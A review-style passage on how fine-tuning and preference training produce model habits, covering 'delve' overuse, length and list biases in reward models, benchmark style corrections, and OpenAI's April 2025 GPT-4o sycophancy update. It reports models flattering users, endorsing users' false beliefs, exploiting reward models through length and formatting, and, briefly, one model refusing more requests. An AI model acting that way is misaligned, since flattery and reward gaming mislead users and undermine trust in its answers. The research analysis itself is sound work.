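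The obvious fix is to include bad answers and give them a negative weight. *RIFT* (2026) notes that standard SFT gives all its examples the same positive weight, and extends the loss to weight each answer by its reward, which may be negative. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Cutting a bad answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the objective by 2.30, and cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% improves it by another 2.30, so training can keep suppressing an answer that has almost disappeared, even as everything else gets worse. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as what remains when developers discard the bad answers to avoid this collapse. Discarding them keeps training stable, but it also pushes the model more strongly to stay close to the data it learned from.

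*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible but wrong answers were much more effective in training than other negative examples. The experiment concerned factual correctness, but if the result also holds for style, the most useful negative example would be a good answer with one unwanted phrase, paired with the same answer without the phrase. Preference training can use such pairs, unlike SFT.

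### Continuing its own text

During SFT, the model learns to continue text from the examples, but in use it must continue text it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SFT never trains a model to recover once its own text no longer resembles the examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) adds that the examples treat every earlier step as correct, so the model builds on its mistakes.

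For style, a slip might be a stock phrase in the middle of a passage that otherwise sounds like the author. Suppose that each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the voice and that, in the worst case, the voice never returns. In a passage of 600 tokens, roughly 450 words, about 149 tokens on average would be out of voice. In a passage of 1,200 tokens, the average would be about 502, more than three times as many for twice the length. If the model recovered immediately after each slip, the averages would be 0.6 and 1.2 tokens. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how quickly they recover, which the SFT loss does not measure.

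A sample from the EDITORS experiments seems to show this problem, although the researchers did not trace its cause. When asked for a survival story in the manner of the American novelist Hamlin Garland, a model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote "we were together" again and again, and only two of the six classifiers classified the story as Garland's.

The same dependence on earlier text can also help. Lin and colleagues found that base models and assistants differ least late in an answer, because a model that has started in the right manner is likely to continue in it. This may partly explain why fine-tuned models imitate novelists so well over 450 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test longer passages, and considered the models of the time unable to keep a long narrative coherent without human help.

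## "Delve", long answers and bullet lists as habits learned from raters

Supervised fine-tuning copies habits that are already common in its examples. Preference training can make a rare habit common, because it magnifies small differences in how often raters choose one answer over another. Many researchers suspect that this is why language models overuse the word "delve". The same process has made answers longer and filled them with bullet points. The evidence for these two effects is stronger than for "delve", because length and lists are easy to count and to vary in experiments.

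### The rise of "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) used a set of 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to compare how often each word appeared in 2020 and in 2024. They selected 50 words whose rise had no obvious explanation, which excluded words such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from those summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed, and "underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45.2. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that scientists used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

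Copying from the training text probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT uses the 21 words so often, although outsiders don't know exactly what OpenAI trained the model on. Juzek and Ward found the words far less common in physics and computer science abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

Another explanation is that the words come from the raters' own English. Technology companies often hire raters in Africa and Asia, and some commentators have suggested that "delve" is more common in varieties such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which collects text from many countries, and found no variety in which they were especially common. This is a weak test for a rare word. Most of the national collections contain about a million words, and "delve" appeared only 0.58 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts.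 Each collection might therefore contain it once or not at all, so the test could miss even a threefold difference between countries.

Evidence from other languages also slightly weakens the dialect explanation. Juzek later compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news text with human writing in 34 languages. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of them. An English dialect can't directly explain a habit in so many languages, but a model that learned the habit in English might carry it over into the others.

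### Evidence that raters are the cause

If preference training is responsible, the overused words should be much rarer in a base model's writing than in that of the assistant made from it. In 2024 Juzek and Ward could test this only indirectly, by measuring how uncertain two versions of Llama 2 were about each word in human and ChatGPT abstracts. The chat version was less uncertain about ChatGPT's abstracts than about the human ones (0.89 against 1.05), while the base version showed almost no difference (1.63 against 1.62). But these figures cover every word in the abstracts, and the 21 overused words are only a small part of the text.

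Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to Llama 3.2-3B Base and to its post-trained version, Instruct, and had both continue the text. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's continuations and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the first figure reflects only one or two occurrences, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of these were also more common in its continuations than in the human-written second halves.

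Post-training therefore raised the frequency of these words well above the human rate. The comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible, because the Instruct model had been through both SFT and direct preference optimisation. Juzek and Ward discount SFT because nobody has found that it causes overuse. But if another model wrote some of the SFT examples, they would have introduced that model's vocabulary.

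Juzek and Ward therefore also tested whether raters prefer text with these words. Their first test, in 2024, was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. They clearly disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The design also put the overused words at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had to include words such as "surpasses" whether or not they suited the research.

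The 2025 experiment avoided both problems. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without any instruction about vocabulary. The researchers threw out every version that contained one of the 21 notorious words, including "delve", and scored the rest by how heavily they used other words that Instruct used more often than Base. They then chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract at the same length. They recruited 400 participants, nine tenths of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, and excluded nearly half for carelessness. The remaining participants chose the high-scoring version in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

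By a standard test, chance alone would produce a lead this large less than one time in a hundred. But that test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and all concerned the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and reported an overwhelmingly significant result (z = 33.2). That analysis, however, compares the average with zero, and people with no preference would average one half. Comparing it with one half instead gives a z of about 1.5, which chance would produce about one time in eight. The preference also varied with the words, and the high-scoring version won only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% otherwise.

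Raters are plausibly the cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. Post-training clearly makes the words more frequent, and raters may slightly prefer text that contains them. Nobody has shown that raters ever preferred "delve" itself. The one experiment that included it found the opposite, but the word was already notorious by then. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters might like such words because raters tend to be young and nearly all of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. They also suggest that hurried raters may take elevated vocabulary as a sign of quality because checking the content takes longer.

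Preference training doesn't always produce a given habit. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a sentence pattern that commercial models overuse in Mandarin. The pattern appeared 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters in the commercial models, but at most 1.41 times in 12 smaller open models, including base, SFT and DPO versions. The difference may come from the raters, the data or the amount of training, and companies publish little about any of these. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) also points to training text, specifically advertising copy and motivational posts from the web, as one source of the emphatic patterns that models favour. This fits with the way preference training multiplies the rate at which a model already uses a pattern.

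### How a 52% preference becomes a habit

A lead of two percentage points sounds too small to matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if answers with some feature win 52% of comparisons against otherwise similar answers, the difference in reward is

$$\log\frac{0.52}{0.48} \approx 0.08.$$

If the rest of the reward is distributed the same way among answers with and without the feature, the formula that Slocum and colleagues gave for two competing answers also applies to these two groups. Training then multiplies the odds of the feature by $(0.52/0.48)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 20 and the odds grow by a factor of about 5. A feature that appeared in 5% of answers had odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these by 5 gives odds of about 1 to 4, so the feature now appears in 21% of answers.

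The table repeats the calculation for other preferences and other values of $\beta$, again for a feature that starts at 5%.

| Share of comparisons won | Reward gap | Rate after training, β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 7% | 10% | 74% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 10% | 21% | 99% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 28% | 74% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 75% | 99% | nearly 100% |

These figures are again for the ideal solution, so the habit may be weaker in practice, or stronger if the reward model overestimates the raters' preference.

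As a remedy, Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards variety, with strength $\alpha$, and the other penalizes text that the reference model makes unlikely, with strength $\beta$. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to its rival, the ideal probability of $y$ becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, so raising $\alpha$ reduces how much the model amplifies the majority's preference. In their experiments, this method produced more varied text than ordinary DPO, with less loss of quality than raising the temperature.

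The remedy keeps a phrase from becoming nearly certain, but it doesn't hold the phrase at its old rate. If the reference model uses one of two equivalent phrases 5% of the time and 52% of raters prefer it, ordinary training at $\beta = 0.05$ raises its share to 21%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the share rises to 34% instead. The exponent on the raters' preference falls from 20 to 10, but the formula also takes the square root of the original odds, which raises the odds of a rare phrase.

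### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the longer answers that RLHF produces to the reward model. Researchers had noticed the effect early, and many had dismissed it as a quirk of the algorithm. Singhal's team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three comparison datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack), and conversations in which a program had produced deliberately better and worse replies (RLCD).

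They first sorted answers into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, gains within groups made up only 2% of the total gain in reward, and the other 98% came from writing longer answers. The within-group share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already near the length limit before training.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says,

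$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer has a target length $L$. Language models standing in for human raters compared the results with the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in the training comparisons | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
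| Average tokens before and after ordinary RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Training with a reward for length alone worked about as well as training with the full reward learned from raters. The automatic judges may favour long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of ordinary RLHF's answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave an average of 141 tokens, but those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged empty repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with fuller descriptions.

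The first two rows show amplification before reinforcement learning starts. On WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores closely tracked length. Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons during training and found that the reward model never reached high confidence on most of them. It learned a small number of easy comparisons, in which raters had usually preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

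These were small models from 2023, but the problem persists. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The researchers' method, which rescales the reward to account for length, left the average at 1,178 and still raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8. So models can score better with a modern judge without writing more, if the reward accounts for length.

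### Lists and bold type

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a given formatting element, such as a list or bold text, and made copies without it, producing 200 pairs for each element. A judge that ignores formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of cases for bold text, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists. Reward models varied widely. One chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%, in line with the comparisons used to train it.

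Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to create such a bias. They removed every comparison with a list from a training set, then added back a few in which the answer with a list always won. A reward model trained without these comparisons chose the version with a list 51% of the time. That rose to 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data, or about one comparison in 700, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

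The researchers then trained language models against these reward models. DPO made lists and bold text more common even when the reward model was trained on the data without them, partly because the starting model already used both heavily. The increase was greater when the model kept producing new answers for the reward model to score during training, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, than when it learned from a fixed set. A model that keeps producing new answers has more chances to hit on features the reward model overrates, such as lists, which are easier to add than a better argument.

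In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' judgments with people's. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, vaguer or more flattering, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Since rewriting can change an answer in other ways, they put the plain version through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, as did four reward models all trained on the same collection of comparisons.

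The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. The presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's choices.

With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. In the training data, when only one of two answers had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. So some stylistic biases reflect what people prefer rather than a mistake by the reward model. People comparing two short answers tend to pick the one with bullet points, and training amplifies that preference until lists appear in answers where the same people might find them tiresome.

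### Correcting the rankings

The first group of corrections changes only how evaluators score models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares answers, used to favor longer answers. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that AlpacaEval's length-controlled version fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then averages the predicted preferences with the effect of length removed. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by human users, rose from 0.93 to 0.98.

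Those votes respond to style as well. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, users put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. In simplified form,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z\big),$$

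where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $z$ holds the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference matters.

Length mattered by far the most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the other two features. On the normalised scale, one extra unit of length would raise the chance of winning an even match to 56%, while one extra unit of lists would raise it to 51%. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so raters' apparent preference for lists was partly a preference for the longer answers that contain them. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

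LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. If some answers are longer because they explain more, the correction takes away credit they deserve. It also misses style features nobody has counted and can't account for other reasons behind a vote. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and noted GPT-4o-mini's lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused more requests. Correcting the ranking doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains on them still teaches the model to write at length.

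Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to such votes. When it released Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", which Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* was not the model Meta had released. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and changed its rules, which had not expressly forbidden customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,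 AiNews reported.

Neither company named the training method, so the episode is weak evidence about any particular algorithm. It does show how far a change of style can raise a model's ranking, although the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

The experimental Maverick's emoticons and enthusiasm fell outside the four features that LMSYS had controlled for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added the number of emojis and the answer's tone, as graded by a Gemini model. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 both dropped in the ranking. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. If tone alone caused that lead, training on these votes at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of a very positive answer over a neutral one by about 300. The new control is also observational, and Arena added it only after developers had found the feature it corrects.

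### Correcting the reward

To change what a model writes, developers have to correct the reward or the comparisons it is based on. The simplest way is to balance the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues got very uneven results from this across three datasets. On Stack, the model's answers became shorter than before RLHF, and the judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly as before, at 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then predicted the raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance, so before balancing it had judged quality mostly by length.

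A second approach trains the reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for the unwanted feature. *ODIN* (2024) did this for length, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to formatting. The two scores together must predict the raters' choices, and an extra loss term pushes the correlation between the quality score and the number of lists or bold passages towards zero. After this training, the reward model chose the version with bold text in 50.5% of matched pairs, down from 89%, and the version with lists in 53%, down from 92.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. Deleting every comparison that contained such formatting removed the bias equally well, but threw away 57% of the data and made the reward model noticeably less accurate.

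Separating the scores works only for features that someone has named and can count. It also makes the quality score uncorrelated with length or lists, even if the better answers in the data are somewhat longer. A list may be the better format for a recipe or a set of instructions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on added comparisons in which the losing answer exaggerated the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because they improved on vagueness and jargon. On lists, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already been close to human preferences and now penalised lists too heavily. Disagreement also rose for flattery, which caused OpenAI more trouble in a deployed model.

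Trying to remove a bias from a reward model can strengthen that bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a method for removing length bias raised the correlation between one reward model's scores and response length from 0.37 to 0.44 on new data. A correction can also worsen a different bias. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. It chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5% before the retraining.

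In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general problem. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and each is some indication of quality. If a developer removes the reward for one, training can still raise the total reward by increasing another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The penalty was responsible, since the same training without it left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

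Developers usually check a correction to the reward on a stored set of comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can show whether the correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far. Training moves the model towards answers that the stored set may barely contain, and the side effects appear in those answers. Developers therefore have to train a model with the corrected reward and measure several features of its new answers at once. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

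## GPT-4o in April 2025 and the update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users. The company withdrew the update within days. A new reward based on users' ratings probably contributed to the flattery. OpenAI later described the training and the pre-release checks in some detail, so this is one of the few cases where outsiders can trace how a bias in ratings affected a widely used product.

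### The update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with the user *sycophancy*. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

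OpenAI had already issued several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each one, its teams tested many small changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The reinforcement learning stage used several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful, and whether users liked it. The weight on each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

The April update changed the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, only that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's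 teams blamed the heavy weight on exchanges users had liked. In all three accounts, user approval contributed to the failure, but OpenAI did not publish how much weight each reward had, so it is unclear whether the new reward would have caused the problem alone.

### How acceptable changes add up

The tilted distribution shows how changes that look acceptable one at a time can fail together. If the total reward is a weighted sum of signals, $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, the exponential in that formula becomes a product,

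$$e^{r/\beta} = \prod_i e^{w_i r_i/\beta},$$

so the signals' effects on the odds of flattery multiply.

Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are flattering, and the existing rewards score these answers 0.2 lower than plain ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, training cuts flattery to about 3%. Then suppose two changes each raise the score of flattering answers by 0.12. With either change alone, plain answers still score higher, and flattery ends up at 10%, half its starting rate. With both, flattering answers score 0.04 higher than plain ones, and their rate rises to 27%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a team has to test the model with both changes combined as well as with each one alone.

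Thumbs ratings are useful because, as OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. The person who asked the question gives it, often within seconds of reading the answer, and it doesn't show whether the advice was good or just pleasant, or how it turned out a month later.

### Why the checks passed

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on stored sets of prompts, known as offline evaluations, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test required before release measured sycophancy.

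The company also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. The tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so it would tend to do well on a test that counted them, whether it had become more helpful or more flattering.

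OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI followed the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

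OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's aim that models act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI had no test of whether a new model met this aim, though its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI should have had such tests, but also asks what they would have shown. Even with a test, somebody has to decide how much flattery is enough to stop a release that does well on everything else.

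OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### The prompt first, then the rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. Willison (2025) compared the old prompt, which included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", with the new one, which instructed the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first suggested that the old prompt had caused the problem, but the company later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

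On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

Changing the prompt was the faster remedy because it didn't require changing the weights. OpenAI expected this to reduce much of the harm, but it published no figures on how much flattery remained and replaced the model before outsiders could find out.

The rollback removed everything the update had added and restored GG, the version released in late March, with all its habits. GG was itself sycophantic. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on Sunday that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost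 its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company could restore a known output distribution exactly, but it couldn't remove only the flattery. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived in August, more than three months after the rollback.

### When training increases agreement

OpenAI's explanation rests on its own unpublished data. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general conditions under which training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. The behaviour they study, agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, is narrower than the one in ChatGPT.

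For such a prompt, let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ the average over the answers that don't agree. (The paper writes $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) After training, the share that agrees is $p^* = p\,m_1/Z$, with $Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. Subtracting $p$ gives

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

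Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. It barely changes if $p$ is close enough to zero, so a model that is already confident in the facts has little sycophancy to amplify.

When the KL penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. A weak penalty gives more influence to the few answers with the highest rewards, which can reverse the result. Suppose that half the reference model's answers agree, and that every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine tenths of the agreeing answers earn 0 and the remaining tenth earn 3, so their average reward is only 0.3. Agreement falls from 50% to 45% at $\beta = 2$, but rises to 85% at $\beta = 0.5$. A developer who runs a trial with light training could therefore conclude that a reward discourages sycophancy, when full training on the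 same reward would greatly increase it.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create a gap between the two groups. Let $P$ be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap in average reward has the same sign as the average of

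$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The reward can favour one kind of answer even when the other wins more often. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours corrections. Raters' strong rejection of the worst flattery can therefore outweigh their mild preference for the rest, at least while training stays light.

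Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, so the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs buttons. A separate rater is less likely to share the user's mistake.

The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added a false suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions with known answers. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a second model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As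 the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, even though those earlier scores were for the first model's answers.

These results support the mechanism, but the reward still favoured the correction on most prompts. The experiment used instructed answers to factual questions, whereas many of the complaints about GPT-4o were about praise and emotional validation, where there may be no correct answer to compare with.

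To stop the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example with charming answers, this comes to 0.86 at $\beta = 0.5$ and brings agreement back from 85% to 50%. The researchers prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the reference model, the corrected model is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. The correction keeps the relative proportions that ordinary training would have produced among agreeing answers and among answers that correct the user.

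They have not trained a model this way. In practice, developers would probably use one penalty for all prompts, which limits average sycophancy but can let it rise on some prompts. Developers would also need a program that reliably detects agreement during training, including implied agreement, and the model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Even a perfect correction would only return sycophancy to its rate in the reference model.

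### One default for many tastes

The formula for $\lambda$ assumes that developers know which answers they don't want. Agreement with a factual error is fairly clearly unwanted, but people disagree about how warm an answer should be, and the same person may want sympathy in one conversation and blunt criticism in the next. OpenAI wrote in its first account of the incident that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

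Training on pooled ratings exaggerates the majority's preferences in tone, just as it does in word choice. If 60% of users prefer warm answers, the other 40% may almost never get the tone they like.

OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities. The need became clearer after GPT-5's release, when some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By late 2025 customers could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Another, "Nerdy", later caused a separate problem with goblins. Selectable personalities help with differences between users because they condition the answer on each person's choice, but they don't determine how much to flatter someone who enjoys it. OpenAI also still had a commercial interest in how often people returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an October 2025 memo with a goal of raising daily active users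 by 5% by the end of the year.

### Rules or judgment

The February 2025 Model Spec had sections on style, including "Be approachable", which described a warm and empathetic default manner, and "Use appropriate style", which OpenAI introduced as guidance on formatting and delivery. In October 2026 the company replaced much of this detail. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, including honesty and care, and argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

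Under OpenAI's updated Model Spec, the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer, though some firmer defaults remain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For example, a user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear that side.

The argument for relying on a model's judgment is that detailed rules conflict and don't fit every case. Anthropic's engineers had this problem in Claude Code, a programming assistant. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's article *Opus 5砍掉超80%系统提示词，我们用AI的方式也该变了* (2026) describes how the system prompt, an added set of instructions and the user could each specify a different amount of code comments. For newer models, the engineers cut more than 80% of the system prompt and told Claude to match the comments, naming and habits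 of the surrounding code. They found no loss of performance in internal coding tests, though such tests are weak evidence about tone in conversation.

Anthropic has also loosened its formatting rules for prose. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares that prompt with the one for Fable 5.0. The older prompt banned bullet points from reports and explanations unless the user asked for a list or ranking. The newer one allows lists wherever they make complicated material clearer. It also explains that Claude should avoid formatting in emotional conversations because it can seem too formal. Both prompts forbid Claude from ever using bullet points when it declines a task.

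Rules are useful because other people can check whether a model follows them. A program can count bullet points in refusals, and users can spot violations themselves. People can disagree about whether an answer showed appropriate care, and a company that uses another model to grade this may reproduce that model's biases. To write rules, a company must also state which behaviour it considers important. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the revision removed or reduced guidance about kindness, curiosity and love of humanity as if these were matters of style.

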